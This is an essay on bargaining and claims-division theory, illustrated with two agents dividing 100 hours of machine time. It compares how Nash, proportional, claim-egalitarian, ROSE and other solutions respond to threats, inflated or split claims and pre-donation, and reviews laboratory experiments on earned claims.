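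Neither player would want to change their impasse action. If player 1 committed to cooperate, the settlement would move to (2, 5), and if player 2 went back to defecting, it would move to (4, 4). But if talks failed, player 2 would get 2 by punishing and 3 by defecting, so the threat works only if player 2 can't reconsider. Treutlein therefore doubts that the model suits people who cannot credibly commit.

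Nash derived the solution both from a model of negotiation and from axioms. According to Treutlein, one of the added axioms is that a party cannot gain by losing some of its available actions. This implies that getting a new way to hurt the other side can never make a party's settlement worse.

### Threat sensitivity in the machine-time case

Suppose A and B each also have 40 hours on a private machine, which the other could disable. They can trade these hours. A payoff of 0 means keeping one's own 40 hours and getting none of the shared 100. If A commits to disabling B's machine if talks fail, the disagreement point d moves from (0, 0) to (0, −40).

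For the Nash solution, the product to maximise becomes *a* × (140 − *a*), where *a* is A's hours. It peaks at *a* = 70, so A gains 20 hours from the threat.

The proportional solution now starts its line towards the claims at (0, −40). A's claim is 120 hours above its disagreement payoff and B's is 100 above, for a total of 220, of which 140 are feasible. Each agent therefore gets 63.6 percent of the way from its disagreement payoff to its claim. A's share rises from 66.7 hours to 76.4, about half the increase under the Nash solution.

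The claim-egalitarian solution subtracts equal losses from the claims and does not use d, so A still gets 80 hours. Gerber's family of solutions lies between the egalitarian and claim-egalitarian solutions. Its reference point gives d a weight of α, so A's share rises by 20α hours, from 80 − 30α to 80 − 10α.

Gupta and Livne's solution starts from the provisional schedule of 50 and 30 hours and uses d only to calculate the ideal point. A's ideal rises from 100 hours to 140, the shared 100 plus B's private 40, so the distance from A's provisional 50 hours to its ideal grows from 50 hours to 90. A's share rises from 58.3 hours to 61.3. If the agents could not trade their private hours, A's ideal would stay at 100 and the threat would have no effect.

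The last column of the table shows what B would gain by making the same threat against A.

| Solution | A's hours without a threat | A's hours after A's threat | A's gain | B's gain from the same threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Gerber's family, α = ½ | 65 | 75 | 10 | 10 |
| Proportional | 66.7 | 76.4 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Gupta-Livne | 58.3 | 61.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Claim-egalitarian | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

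Under the proportional solution, a threat is worth twice as much to A as to B because A's claim is twice as large. A can therefore also gain from a threat that would hurt both agents equally. If each would lose 40 hours in an impasse, Nash's solution stays at 50 and 50, but the proportional solution raises A's share from 66.7 hours to 70.8.

Claims do not always weaken threats, either. If the promises were for 360 and 180 hours, the proportional division without threats would still be 66.7 and 33.3. A's threat would then raise A's share to 86.9, a slightly larger increase than under Nash. The proportional solution protects B well only when the agents could come fairly close to meeting all the claims.

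Adding claims reduces the reward for threats in the basic example, but a solution reliably removes that reward only if it does not measure gains from the disagreement point d. The claim-egalitarian solution meets this condition, as do L'Haridon and Navarro's solutions when the reference outcome is feasible. Herrero's adjusted proportional solution also meets it in this example if A's claim is first cut to the 100 hours available. It then starts from what each agent concedes to the other, and gives 70 and 30 with or without the threat.

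### Outside options as floors

A solution should not ignore d altogether. Suppose that if A walks away, A gets 90 hours from another supplier and B gets nothing. The claim-egalitarian solution offers A only 80 hours, so A would leave.

The extended solution avoids this by treating d as a floor. It lowers both payoffs from the claims of 120 and 60 until they reach 90 and 30. A's payoff stops at 90, the number of hours A could secure alone, while B's keeps falling to 10, where the division becomes feasible.

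If the other supplier offered only 30 hours, the floor would have no effect and the settlement would stay at 80 and 20. Either offer changes Nash's solution if it is entered as A's disagreement payoff. A then gets 65 hours with an offer of 30 and 95 with an offer of 90.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, criticised economists for using outside options as disagreement payoffs. Their strategic analysis predicts that an outside option affects the deal only if its holder would otherwise leave. In their experiment, this prediction did well compared with the conventional one.

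*Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* studies a seller who faces two buyers with valuations h and l, where h is higher. As the parties become more patient, the principle predicts a price of h/2 or l, whichever is larger. With h = 100, a second buyer who would pay 30 leaves the price at 50, but one who would pay 90 raises it to 90. The prediction holds when strategies depend only on the current state of the bargaining. If the parties can also respond to past behaviour, any price from 50 to 100 is possible.

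Ray and Vohra (2024) apply a similar distinction to groups. Their solution uses what a coalition could obtain by itself to limit the acceptable settlements, but doesn't subtract it from payoffs as it does with disagreement points.

A floor helps a party that has a good alternative of its own, but only up to the value of that alternative. A threat lowers the other party's floor, which usually changes nothing because that party would have received more than its floor anyway.

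The exception is when the floor was already binding. If A claims 120 hours and B claims 10, the extended claim-egalitarian solution gives them 100 and 0. Once A threatens B's machine, B's floor falls from 0 to −40 and the settlement moves to 105 and −5, so B has to hand over five of its private hours. To prevent this, the floor must be what B could secure without A's interference.

### Why a party that can threaten might accept such a rule

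The main objection to these solutions is that a party able to make threats has no reason to accept a rule that ignores threats. The claim-egalitarian solution gives A 80 hours, so A has little reason to object, but it gives B only 20. B could get 70 under Nash's solution by threatening A's machine, so B would presumably reject the claim-egalitarian solution. An arbitrator could impose it, but without one, each agent would have to prefer it to open bargaining.

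One answer is that preparing threats uses up resources. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties who both claim a piece of land. Each first divides its resources between guns and productive labour. More guns improve its chance of winning a fight but leave less for production. The parties then divide the land by a rule they knew in advance.

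The model covers three rules: split-the-surplus, equal sacrifice and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Split-the-surplus gives the parties equal gains over fighting, while equal sacrifice leaves them equally far below their ideal payoffs. If the parties are identical, both do best under equal sacrifice and worst under split-the-surplus. Under split-the-surplus, a party that buys a gun gets all the benefit in bargaining but bears only part of the cost, because the gun also shrinks the surplus they share. Under equal sacrifice, buying a gun lowers the buyer's own ideal payoff and helps only indirectly, by lowering the rival's ideal payoff.

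Equal sacrifice still benefits both agents if they are similar enough or the land is valuable enough. If they are very different and the land has little value, no rule is best for both. So a weak agent may be unable to use efficiency arguments to persuade a much stronger one to give up threats.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds gains from trade. When these gains are large, equal sacrifice, split-the-surplus, or both can support peace without arming, whereas Nash's solution always leads to some arming. When the gains are small, every rule considered leads to arming.

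These results don't carry over directly to machine time. If every hour is worth the same, all three of Anbarci and colleagues' rules give A 70 hours after its threat, because the threat raises A's ideal payoff. The claim-egalitarian solution gives A less reason to prepare a threat, because the threat doesn't change the promises. But the agents would have to commit to that solution before investing in threats. They would not have to limit or inspect each other's preparations. Anbarci and colleagues assume that agents cannot do this by contract.

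Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which norms a society can sustain most easily when people can impose a different outcome at a cost. The answer may be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of money, depending on what determines that cost. By the same reasoning, a norm of honouring recorded promises needs some penalty for breaking it, because agents who agree that the norm is fair may still break it.

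### Refusing settlements reached by threat

B could also make threats unprofitable by committing to refuse any settlement that rewards them. Treutlein thinks it reasonable to assume that rational agents would not give in to coercion, and that they should not use a threatened outcome as the disagreement point.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested accepting an unfair offer only some of the time, just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Suppose B considers 66.7 hours for A and 33.3 for B fair, but A threatens B's machine and demands 76.4 hours. If B accepts with a probability slightly below 87 percent, A can expect slightly less than 66.7 hours and so gains nothing from the threat.

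If A goes ahead anyway, this policy gives B about 15.6 hours on average, compared with 23.6 from giving in, because A sometimes disables its machine. B benefits only if A learns of the policy before making its threat and believes that B will follow it even when giving in would be better. If A has already bound itself to carry out the threat, a firm refusal leads to the damage. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before the other, perhaps before it understands the situation well.

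B also needs to know what counts as a threat. Treutlein notes that the difference between extortion and a fair trade depends on what would have happened by default, and shows that this can be hard to decide. In one example, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues its own goals. The first two could adopt a common plan that gives them 8 each but leaves the third with 5. They want the plan because it benefits them, not because it hurts anyone. The third player might still call it a threat, because it would lose 10 units, and no agreement can give the three players 8, 8 and 15.

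Treutlein suggests an alternative baseline, which is what a player could secure if the others formed any group they liked and chose, from the plans efficient for that group, the one worst for the player. This allows the two players' plan but rules out purely destructive actions. A recorded promise is a simpler baseline when both agents accept it. They can calculate the division from the promises alone, and B can refuse demands that exceed it.

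### The ROSE value

The ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), proposed on the internet forum LessWrong in 2022, is a bargaining solution designed to resist threats. It applies to agents that can pay each other, and assumes that an agent will act in its own interest unless someone pays it to do otherwise.

Suppose B is choosing between two schedules for some other machines, and A can only pay B, in hours. The first schedule gives A 10 hours and B 40, and the second gives A 50 and B 30. The second produces 30 more hours in total, but B prefers the first. Under the ROSE value, A pays B 10 hours to choose the second, so that each ends up with 40. (In practice, A would add a tiny amount to make B strictly prefer it.)

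Now suppose B finds a third schedule that gives A −60 hours and B 20. In the variable-threat game, B would commit to using this schedule if talks failed, which would raise its share of the settlement from 55 hours to 80. The ROSE value stays at 40 hours each, because B would choose the third schedule only as a threat.

When both agents have actions to choose, one moves first and takes as much as it can while giving the other just enough to cooperate. The other then takes whatever further gains are available. The ROSE value averages the results over the two orders. It doesn't change if agents acquire buttons that destroy each other's payoffs regardless of what the other does. Pressing such a button lowers the victim's payoff equally whether or not it cooperates, so the victim needs the same inducement to cooperate as before.

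The method is less effective against conditional threats, which harm the victim only if it refuses to do what the threatener wants. One example is A's threat to disable B's machine if talks fail. Such threats can still benefit the threatener, but the benefit depends on what the threatener can obtain for itself and does not keep growing with the damage.

The method also requires the agents to know each other's options and payoffs, and to agree to use it. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE outcomes, so the agents may need to bargain again over which to choose. Because the ROSE value doesn't use claims, it would divide the 100 hours equally in the basic machine-time case, whatever the provider had promised.

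### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Two other proposals aim to reduce the damage when someone carries out a threat. Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals, where an agent adopts an additional goal that its owner does not otherwise care about, so that threats will target that goal. For example, B might be designed to treat the deletion of a worthless file as equivalent to losing 40 hours. A can then threaten to delete the file instead of threatening the machine. If talks fail and A deletes the file, B's owner loses nothing of value.

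For this to work, A must be able to verify that B has the surrogate goal, and threatening the file must be no harder than threatening the machine. B must also give in to both threats equally readily. If B resisted threats to the file more firmly, A would go back to threatening the machine, and if B gave in to them more easily, A might make threats it otherwise wouldn't. Since B concedes as much as before, A still gets 76.4 hours under the proportional solution.

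Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement, for people who delegate decisions to agents. Two such people change their agents' instructions so that every possible outcome is at least as good for both of them as the corresponding outcome under the old instructions. The change is "safe" because neither person needs to predict how the agents will bargain.

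For example, A's and B's owners could tell their agents to negotiate as if A might disable B's machine, but to record a symbolic penalty instead if talks fail. The agents would reach any agreement they would have reached anyway, and B's machine would keep running if they failed. With a 10 percent chance of failure, this saves B's owner 4 hours on average and leaves A's owner no worse off, provided A's owner had no other reason to want the damage.

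The owners must be able to commit to the new instructions and show each other that the agents will follow them. They must also be confident that the agents will bargain as they would have under the old instructions. An agent that knows the penalty is only symbolic may hold out for more, which could make talks fail more often. When the instructions work as intended, they prevent the damage but leave the division unchanged, so A keeps any hours it gained by making the threat.

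## The game theory of inflated claims

If a settlement depends only on the promises, A gains nothing by threatening B, but it may gain by exaggerating its claim. Suppose A claims 240 hours instead of 120 and nobody checks. Constrained equal losses then gives A all 100 hours. B can exaggerate too, for instance by claiming 120 hours instead of 60. The table lists A's hours first, then B's.

| Rule | Recorded promises (120 and 60) | A claims 240 | B claims 120 |
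|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 66.7 and 33.3 | 80 and 20 | 50 and 50 |
| Constrained equal losses | 80 and 20 | 100 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Contested garment | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 50 and 50 |
| Constrained equal awards | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

Under the contested garment rule, any part of a claim above the 100 available hours doesn't count. A's real promise is already above 100, so A gains nothing by exaggerating. Capping claims at 100 would stop A from gaining under the proportional and equal-losses rules too. But B's promise is below 100, so B can still gain 20 hours under the contested garment rule by exaggerating. Exaggeration doesn't change the equal-awards division because both claims are already above 50.

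An agent can inflate a claim by overstating a promise, obtaining real promises it does not need, or dividing one promise among several identities. A rule that prevents one of these can encourage another.

### Claims that nobody can check

In a game that Nash introduced in 1953, each party demands a share and receives it if the demands are compatible. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. When the parties are dividing a fixed amount, economists call the game divide-the-dollar. In *(In)efficiency and equitability of equilibrium outcomes in a family of bargaining games*, Karagözoğlu, Keskin and Sağlam (2022) studied a milder penalty, in which each unit of excess demand destroys α units of the supply and a bankruptcy rule divides what remains. Nobody has a genuine claim, so the game describes agents whose promises can't be verified.

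If α is zero and the rule is proportional, everyone claims the whole supply and gets an equal share. A positive penalty may not stop agents from inflating their claims. Suppose α is 1 and three agents claim 20, 30 and 50 hours, which exactly uses up the supply. If the first agent raises its claim to 30, the penalty removes ten hours, but the agent gets 30/110 of the remaining 90, or about 24.5 hours. It gains because it alone benefits from its larger claim, while all three agents share the loss of the ten hours.

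This problem gets worse as the number of agents, n, increases. If n is greater than α + 1, every equilibrium under the proportional rule wastes part of the supply. Once the penalty is large enough that agents stop claiming everything, the fraction wasted is

1 − (α + 1)/n

With ten agents and α = 1, each agent claims 18 hours. The claims exceed the supply by 80 hours, so 80 hours disappear and each agent gets 2 instead of 10. With a hundred agents, 98 percent of the supply disappears.

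A mild penalty can be worse than none. With ten agents and any α up to about 0.1, everyone still claims all 100 hours, so raising the penalty only destroys more hours. At 0.1 the loss is about 89 hours. The waste falls as α rises further and ends when α reaches 9. Karagözoğlu and colleagues see some merit in Nash's harsh penalty because it prevents waste however many players there are. But that penalty doesn't determine how the hours are divided, since any set of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium. The agents need some other way to coordinate on one of these, and recorded promises might provide it even if nobody enforces them.

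Under constrained equal awards, any positive penalty leads each of the ten agents to claim 10 hours, and nothing is destroyed, except in equilibria where the others' claims are already large enough to destroy everything. An agent that gets less than it claims can trim its claim slightly without reducing its award from a given supply, and the smaller penalty leaves more to divide. An agent claiming less than an equal share can safely ask for more.

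The rule works well in this game partly because there are no real claims to respect. A and B would each claim 50 hours regardless of A's larger promise. That is acceptable if nobody can verify the promises, but if someone can look them up, the rule sacrifices a lot to prevent lies.

### Penalties and verification

If one agent claims an hour more than the recorded promises, the proportional rule gives A an extra 0.19 hours or B an extra 0.37. Constrained equal losses gives either agent an extra half hour, while the contested garment rule gives B an extra half hour and gives A nothing extra. Either agent would therefore be worse off lying under any of the four rules if each false hour lost them more than half an hour, provided the other agent is honest.

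The economist Steven Landsburg modelled claimants who know their own claims privately and for whom a larger misstatement costs more. In the special case where the claims add up to exactly the amount available, the only rule that makes honesty optimal is a generalised form of constrained equal losses. This is surprising, because equal losses rewards exaggeration heavily when there is a shortage. But the result assumes that the supply covers every claim, so it gives little guidance about the machine-time case, where the promises exceed the supply by 80 hours.

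Audits are one way to deter lying. Suppose an auditor catches a false claim one time in ten and then restores the honest division. Under the contested garment rule, B can gain 20 hours by claiming 100 or more. The audit lowers its expected gain to 18 hours, so only a fine of more than 180 hours would deter it. B has only 30 hours at stake, so the fine would have to come out of something else that B owns. If the provider can check every promise against its records, fines are unnecessary, because removing the false hours leaves B with no gain.

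### Choosing a reference point

In Karagözoğlu and Keskin's model, loss-averse parties choose the reference points that an arbitrator will use in the Gupta-Livne solution. A higher reference point brings a larger award but makes a breakdown more painful, so the parties limit their exaggeration even though no one audits their claims.

Suppose B's reference point is 30 hours and each agent's ideal is 100. A's award is then 41.2 hours if A chooses a reference point of zero, 58.3 if it chooses 50, and 70 if it chooses 70. But if talks fail, A gets nothing and also feels a loss proportional to its reference point. With Shalev's utility function and a loss-aversion coefficient of 1, A does better with a reference point of 70 than with zero if the chance of a breakdown is below about 29 percent. With a coefficient of 2, the limit falls to 17 percent.

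Intermediate choices are never best for A in this example, because each additional hour in the reference point raises the award by more than the previous hour did. A small increase in the risk of breakdown can therefore change A's demand from 70 hours to zero. Karagözoğlu and Keskin also show that in equilibrium the two reference points never add up to more than is feasible. In the example, A's 70 hours and B's 30 equal the total supply, so the arbitrator has nothing left to divide.

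The restraint depends on a party actually judging outcomes against the reference point it announces. If an AI agent could tell the arbitrator that it expected 70 hours while privately expecting nothing, a breakdown would be no worse for it than before. The model is more plausible for someone who has told colleagues what to expect, or made plans around a number, and so can't easily abandon that reference point.

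### Acquiring real claims in advance

Verification does not stop an agent from obtaining a genuine promise only because it might be useful in a shortage. An auditor would find the promise in the provider's records and confirm it. States that share a river can do something similar by expanding their irrigation before they negotiate.

Research on bankruptcy measures how much the division rule affects such earlier decisions. *On the investment implications of bankruptcy laws* (Kıbrıs and Kıbrıs, 2013) models creditors who decide how much to invest in a firm that may fail. If the firm succeeds, each investment earns a return *r*. If it fails, a fraction β of the total investment survives, and a rule divides it among the creditors.

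The rules differ in how much of an extra unit of investment the creditor loses when the firm fails. With two creditors and β = 0.4, the loss is 0.6 under proportional division. It is only 0.3 under equal losses, because the other creditor bears half of it. Under equal awards it is 0.8, because the other creditor gets half of whatever survives. When everyone invests a positive amount, total investment is

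K × ln[πr ÷ ((1 − π)m)]

where π is the probability of success and m is the loss on an extra unit. K depends on the creditors' aversion to risk, the return and the fraction that survives, but not on the rule. A smaller m means more investment, which explains the ranking that Thomson reports, with equal losses producing the most investment and equal awards the least.

In *An Experimental Study of the Investment Implications of Bankruptcy Laws*, Büyükboyacı, Gürdal and colleagues (2019) tested these predictions on 352 students in Ankara. In each round, each student in a pair received 400 tokens and chose how much to put into a joint project, which either doubled in value or fell to 40 percent of its original value. Every student played under proportional division and one of the other rules. The table gives the average investment per student.

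| Chance of success | Equal losses | Proportional, same students | Equal awards | Proportional, same students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 221 | 194 | 131 | 165 |
| 45% | 291 | 272 | 186 | 217 |
| 60% | 293 | 281 | 256 | 289 |

All six differences are in the predicted direction, but only two are significant at the 5 percent level in tests on the averages for each group of four students: equal losses at a 45 percent chance of success and equal awards at 60 percent. A regression using every round gave clearer results. Compared with proportional division, equal losses raised a pair's total investment by about 43 tokens, and equal awards lowered it by about 69.

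More investment is not necessarily better for the creditors. Kıbrıs and Kıbrıs found that when everyone invests, the worst-off creditor does better under proportional division than under equal awards or equal losses. Proportional division also gives a higher sum of utilities than equal losses, but whether it gives a higher sum than equal awards depends on the parameter values.

Unlike investments in a firm, promises of machine time don't increase the amount to be divided. Suppose the agents know that exactly 100 hours will be available, that the provider will divide them in proportion to the hours promised, and that obtaining each promised hour takes effort worth a quarter of an hour of machine time. In equilibrium, two agents collect promises for 100 hours each. Each puts in effort worth 25 hours and receives 50, so the effort uses up half the value of the machine time. With ten agents,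 it would use up 90 percent. Even if every promise is genuine, the agents would be better off agreeing beforehand to collect fewer.

A cap of 100 hours would not change the outcome for two agents in this example, since neither exceeds it. The provider could instead charge more for promises or count only those made before a certain date. But if it announces the date in advance, agents have a reason to rush to register promises beforehand.

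### Splitting and merging claims

Suppose B divides its 60-hour claim equally between two identities. Proportional division still gives B 33.3 hours in total, because the sum of the claims has not changed. Constrained equal awards, which was the safest rule against exaggeration, now gives each of B's identities its full 30 hours and leaves A with 40. A could respond by dividing its 120-hour claim equally among twelve identities. If B then returned to one, A would get 92.3 hours and B would get 7.7.

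The equal-losses rule has the opposite effect. B's two identities would get only 6.7 hours between them, instead of the 20 B would get as a single claimant, so small claimants gain by merging. Under the Talmud rule, the effect depends on the supply. If A splits its claim into two claims of 60, its total falls from 70 hours to 66.7 when 100 hours are available, but rises from 30 to 40 when only 60 are available.

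Ching and Kakkar (2000), in *A Market Approach to the Bankruptcy Problem*, prove that the proportional rule is the only one under which claimants never gain by splitting or merging. They assume that the rule always distributes the whole amount and gives nobody a negative amount. Earlier proofs needed further conditions.

The central idea is that equal pieces of a claim must bring equal amounts:

- If all the agents except A merged, their combined award would have to stay the same. What is left for A would also stay the same, so A's award can depend only on its own claim and the total of the others.
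- If one agent transfers a claim to another, a third agent's award therefore doesn't change. The two must then have the same amount between them as before, so it makes no difference who holds a given claim.
- An agent with a claim of 20 hours must get what two agents with claims of 10 would get together. If the claims total 180 hours, we can divide them into 18 blocks of 10. Each block must bring the same award, and since together they bring 100 hours, each brings 5.6.

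Ching and Kakkar reach the result by imagining a market in which creditors trade claims before the division. Suppose three agents each claim 60 hours out of 100 available. Under constrained equal awards, each expects 33.3 hours. The first agent then buys 50 hours of claims from the second and sells them to the third at the same price. The claims become 60, 10 and 110, and the awards become 45, 10 and 45. The first agent gains 11.7 hours, although its own claim and its cash are unchanged. The market has no equilibrium as long as such trades are profitable. They are never profitable under the proportional rule, where a claim to one hour sells for the 0.56 hours it will bring.

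The theorem shows that the proportional rule is the only one immune to splitting and merging, but this rule also rewards exaggeration because awards rise with the size of the claim. Capping claims does not solve this if an agent can claim under several names. If A claims 240 hours under one name, the capped proportional rule gives it 62.5 hours. If it claims 80 hours under each of three names, no claim exceeds the cap, and A gets 80 hours. A cap therefore works only if the provider knows which claims belong to the same agent, which for AI agents would require some form of identity check. Verifying promises and dividing proportionally is probably easier than leaving claims unchecked and relying on equal awards, because the provider already has a record of what it promised.

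### Claiming particular hours

Even when everyone knows the size of each claim, the agents may be able to choose which hours to claim. In the game O'Neill proposed in 1982, each agent claims particular parts of the estate, and agents who claim the same part share it equally, so each tries to claim parts that the others don't. If we cap A's claim at 100 hours, A claims every hour and B claims any 60. They share those 60 hours equally, so A gets 70 and B gets 30, which is the contested garment division. Neither could do better by claiming different hours.

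O'Neill let each party claim a given part only once. Atlamaz, Berden and colleagues (2008), in *Non-Cooperative Solutions for Claims Problems*, removed this limit and divided each part in proportion to the number of claims on it. With two parties, neither claiming more than the estate, the equilibrium payoff is still

(E + own claim − other's claim) ÷ 2

With many parties, the change can help those with the largest claims. In one example, scaled to 100 hours, two parties claim 90 hours each and fifteen claim 20 each. If the two large parties claim some hours twice, each can get 20 hours in equilibrium, compared with at most 19 if they don't.

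Without a cap, there may be no equilibrium. A has 120 hours of claims to place on 100 hours, so it must claim some hours twice. It does best to double up on hours that B also claims, since a second claim on hours that only A claims gains it nothing. B then prefers to move its claims from those hours to ones that A has claimed only once. A moves its double claims to follow B, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

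The agents can settle if they may spread their claims as thinly as they like. Atlamaz and colleagues proved that everyone then spreads their claim evenly over the whole estate, which leads to a proportional division of 66.7 hours for A and 33.3 for B. The same two promises can therefore produce different divisions depending on the provider's booking system. A gains nothing from a promise above 100 hours if agents can book each hour only once, but every additional promised hour helps if they can attach any amount of priority to an hour.

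### Giving part of a payoff away

The economist Murat Sertel found a manipulation called *pre-donation*, in which a party commits before talks begin to give the other a fixed fraction of whatever it gets.

Suppose the 100 hours are worth 100 units to A but only 60 to B, because A's work is more valuable, and the agents can't otherwise pay each other. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each, worth 50 units to A and 30 to B. Now A commits to give B 30 percent of its payoff. If A gets *t* hours, the Nash product becomes

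0.7*t* × (60 − 0.3*t*)

This is largest when A takes all 100 hours, so A keeps 70 units and gives B 30. A gains 20 units, and B has as much as before. The result matches the Talmud's contested garment awards for claims of 100 and 60, as the title of *The Nash bargaining solution manipulated by pre-donations is Talmudic* (1993) indicates. *Nash bargaining solution under predonation* confirms that, when the frontier is a straight line, the party with the higher ideal payoff gains from its best pre-donation and the other's payoff stays the same.

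The recipient can also gain. *Two-Player Bargaining Problems with Unilateral Pre-donation* (Saglam, 2022) shows that this happens under a range of solutions when an extra unit for the donor reduces the other party's payoff by less than one unit, though not too much less. For example, under the egalitarian solution, A and B would each get 37.5 units without a donation. If A committed to give away half its payoff, A would take all the hours and each would get 50 units.

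Unlike an inflated claim, a pre-donation in these examples does not make the other party worse off, and it moves the hours to the agent that can use them best. A must commit to the donation before the talks, because once it has all 100 hours it would rather keep all 100 units.

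## Laboratory experiments on earned and conflicting claims

The theory so far assumes that the parties accept one another's claims, or that a court or arbitrator will enforce them. Laboratory experiments can test whether people respect a claim when nothing compels them to. Typically, participants earn their claims in a quiz or a task and then learn that there isn't enough money to pay everyone in full.

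### A salary budget that shrinks

Gächter and Riedl paired 90 first-year students in Vienna and told each pair to imagine that they headed two departments of a firm. The firm had a salary budget of 2,490 points and a policy of paying 1,660 to the better performer and 830 to the other. A 16-question general knowledge quiz decided who was the better performer. Each pair then rolled dice, and in eleven cases out of twelve the budget fell to 2,050 points, worth about €15. The small chance of full payment gave the students a reason to take the quiz seriously. If the budget fell, the pair had 15 minutes to agree on a division and received nothing if they failed.

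As in the machine-time case, one claim is twice as large as the other, but here the budget covers 82 percent of the claims instead of 56 percent. The rules for claims problems would divide the budget as follows.

| Division | Winner's points | Loser's points | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1,025 | 1,025 | 50% |
| Constrained equal awards | 1,220 | 830 | 59.5% |
| Proportional | 1,367 | 683 | 66.7% |
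| Constrained equal losses or contested garment | 1,440 | 610 | 70.2% |

Before bargaining, each participant stated privately what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The average answer gave the winner 62.8 percent, and the most common answer was the proportional division. Winners and losers nearly agreed, with averages of 64.0 and 61.6 percent. Most losers therefore seem to have felt obliged to respect the winner's claim, at least when saying so cost them no money.

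Both winners and losers asked for more when bargaining than they thought fair. Winners who made the first offer considered 66.7 percent fair for themselves and asked for 71.6 percent, while losers who made the first offer considered 61.1 percent fair for the winner and offered 52.4 percent. Still, both winners and losers who thought a larger share fair for the winner tended to agree to give the winner more.

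Of the 44 pairs that bargained for real money, 37 reached an agreement. (The dice gave one other pair their full claims.) The winner received 60.5 percent on average, close to the constrained equal awards share, but agreements varied considerably. The proportional split was the most common, some winners got more than that, and only 11 percent of agreements were equal splits.

In earlier experiments, pairs with equal bargaining positions and no claims almost always split the money equally, so the claims seem to have moved about ten percent of the budget from loser to winner. Quiz scores predicted neither concessions nor settlements, which suggests that winners did not gain simply by being cleverer negotiators. The messages also point to a sense of obligation. Of the losers' 28 messages about fairness, 13 argued for rewarding the better performance, though usually with less than the winner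 wanted.

An equal split had an unusual disadvantage in this experiment because it would have given the loser 1,025 points, more than the 830 they could have received without the budget cut. A pair could reject it on the principle that nobody should profit from a shortage, which alone gives the winner 59.5 percent. With an equal split, A and B would both get less than they were promised, so they might find it harder to reject.

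The experimenters also did a lot to make the claims seem legitimate, describing the firm's past policy and telling the winner that they had earned a salary claim. Real parties often dispute whether a claim is legitimate, and the students may have followed the experimenters' cue. But the story of the firm is unlikely to explain everything. *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game* (Bolton and Karagözoğlu, 2016) reports that settlements shifted when the claims changed in a 2006 follow-up by Gächter and Riedl. L'Haridon and Navarro's results with unequal earnings support the same conclusion.

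### Which rule people choose

Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, asked more directly which division rule people favour. They put 300 students in Alicante into groups of three, with claims of 49, 46 and 5 pesetas on a total of 20. The students chose between three rules:

- Equal awards would give them 7.5, 7.5 and 5.
- Proportional division would give them 9.8, 9.2 and 1.
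- Equal losses would give them 11.5, 8.5 and 0.

In the main game, each member of a group chose a rule without consulting the others. Those who chose the same rule as at least one other member received what that rule awarded them. Anyone else got nothing and paid a small fine. Agreement on any of the three rules is therefore an equilibrium, so the students needed some way to guess which one the others would choose.

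The groups of three converged on the proportional rule. When the instructions described a bank's bankruptcy, all three members chose it in 55 percent of the first ten rounds and 89 percent of the last ten. When the instructions gave only the payoffs, the figures were 28 and 66 percent. Groups almost never agreed on either of the other two rules.

With these numbers, the proportional rule is best for the middle claimant and second best for the other two, so it would be a natural compromise even if nobody thought it fair. One participant explained choosing it because it was neither the best nor the worst option. But participants could have reached the same compromise without the bankruptcy story, and they agreed more often when they were given the story, which suggests that ideas about fairness also helped.

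These ideas had little influence when the game gave one person control. The students also played three other games, each designed so that a different rule's division was the only equilibrium outcome. In each, at least 96 percent of plays ended with that division, including in the game where it gave nothing to the person with the smallest claim.

Herrero and colleagues also asked 164 other students to act as outsiders and divide the same amount in six situations. The table shows the percentage who chose each rule.

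| Claimants | Equal awards | Proportional | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors in a failed bank | 6 | 89 | 5 |
| Shareholders in the bank | 6 | 68 | 26 |
| Charities that the bank had agreed to support | 12 | 46 | 42 |
| Creditors of someone who has died | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Sons promised money by their father | 38 | 61 | 1 |
| Taxpayers sharing a tax bill | 11 | 56 | 33 |

The proportional rule had the most support every time, but its lead ranged from 4 to 83 percentage points. Support for it was highest where the claimants had handed over money, as depositors, creditors and shareholders had, and lower where they were waiting for a gift. If machine time is similar, whether A paid for its 120 hours could matter, but a welfarist solution ignores this.

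In that survey, the claims were hypothetical and the students could choose only from three rules. Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues (2015) removed both restrictions in *Fairness in bankruptcy situations*. Their 109 students at a Norwegian business school spent 31 short rounds working for five imaginary firms, on tasks such as counting black squares. Each time they met a production target, they earned a claim of 15 kroner on the firm. For each student, three of the firms then went bankrupt, with enough money left to cover 35, 50 or 65 percent of the claims. Other students, who had no stake in the outcome, divided what remained between pairs of claimants however they liked. Nobody could influence them by bargaining.

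From 426 such decisions, Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 85 percent of the students favoured proportional division, 11.5 percent equal losses and 3 percent equal awards. Their statistical model allows for mistakes, and the actual decisions did not always follow these rules. On average, the smaller claimant held 29.6 percent of the claims and received 33.1 percent of the money. In 11 percent of decisions, a claimant received more than their claim.

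More than half of the students said they were at least somewhat familiar with bankruptcy law, so some may have applied its proportional rule because they had learned it. The results are still good evidence that an arbitrator who divided machine time proportionally would seem fair to people like these students. They are weaker evidence about negotiation, because Gächter and Riedl's participants also most often considered proportional division fair, but many settled for something closer to equality.

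### Disagreement about what is fair

Claims can also delay or prevent an agreement when the two sides disagree about what the claims justify. In 23 of Gächter and Riedl's 45 pairs, the shares that the two participants considered fair for themselves added up to more than the whole budget. These pairs made smaller and later concessions, and when they reached an agreement, it took them 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for the others. Pairs who settled in the last minute had differed by 5.2 percentage points on the winner's fair share, while those who settled earlier had differed by 0.3.

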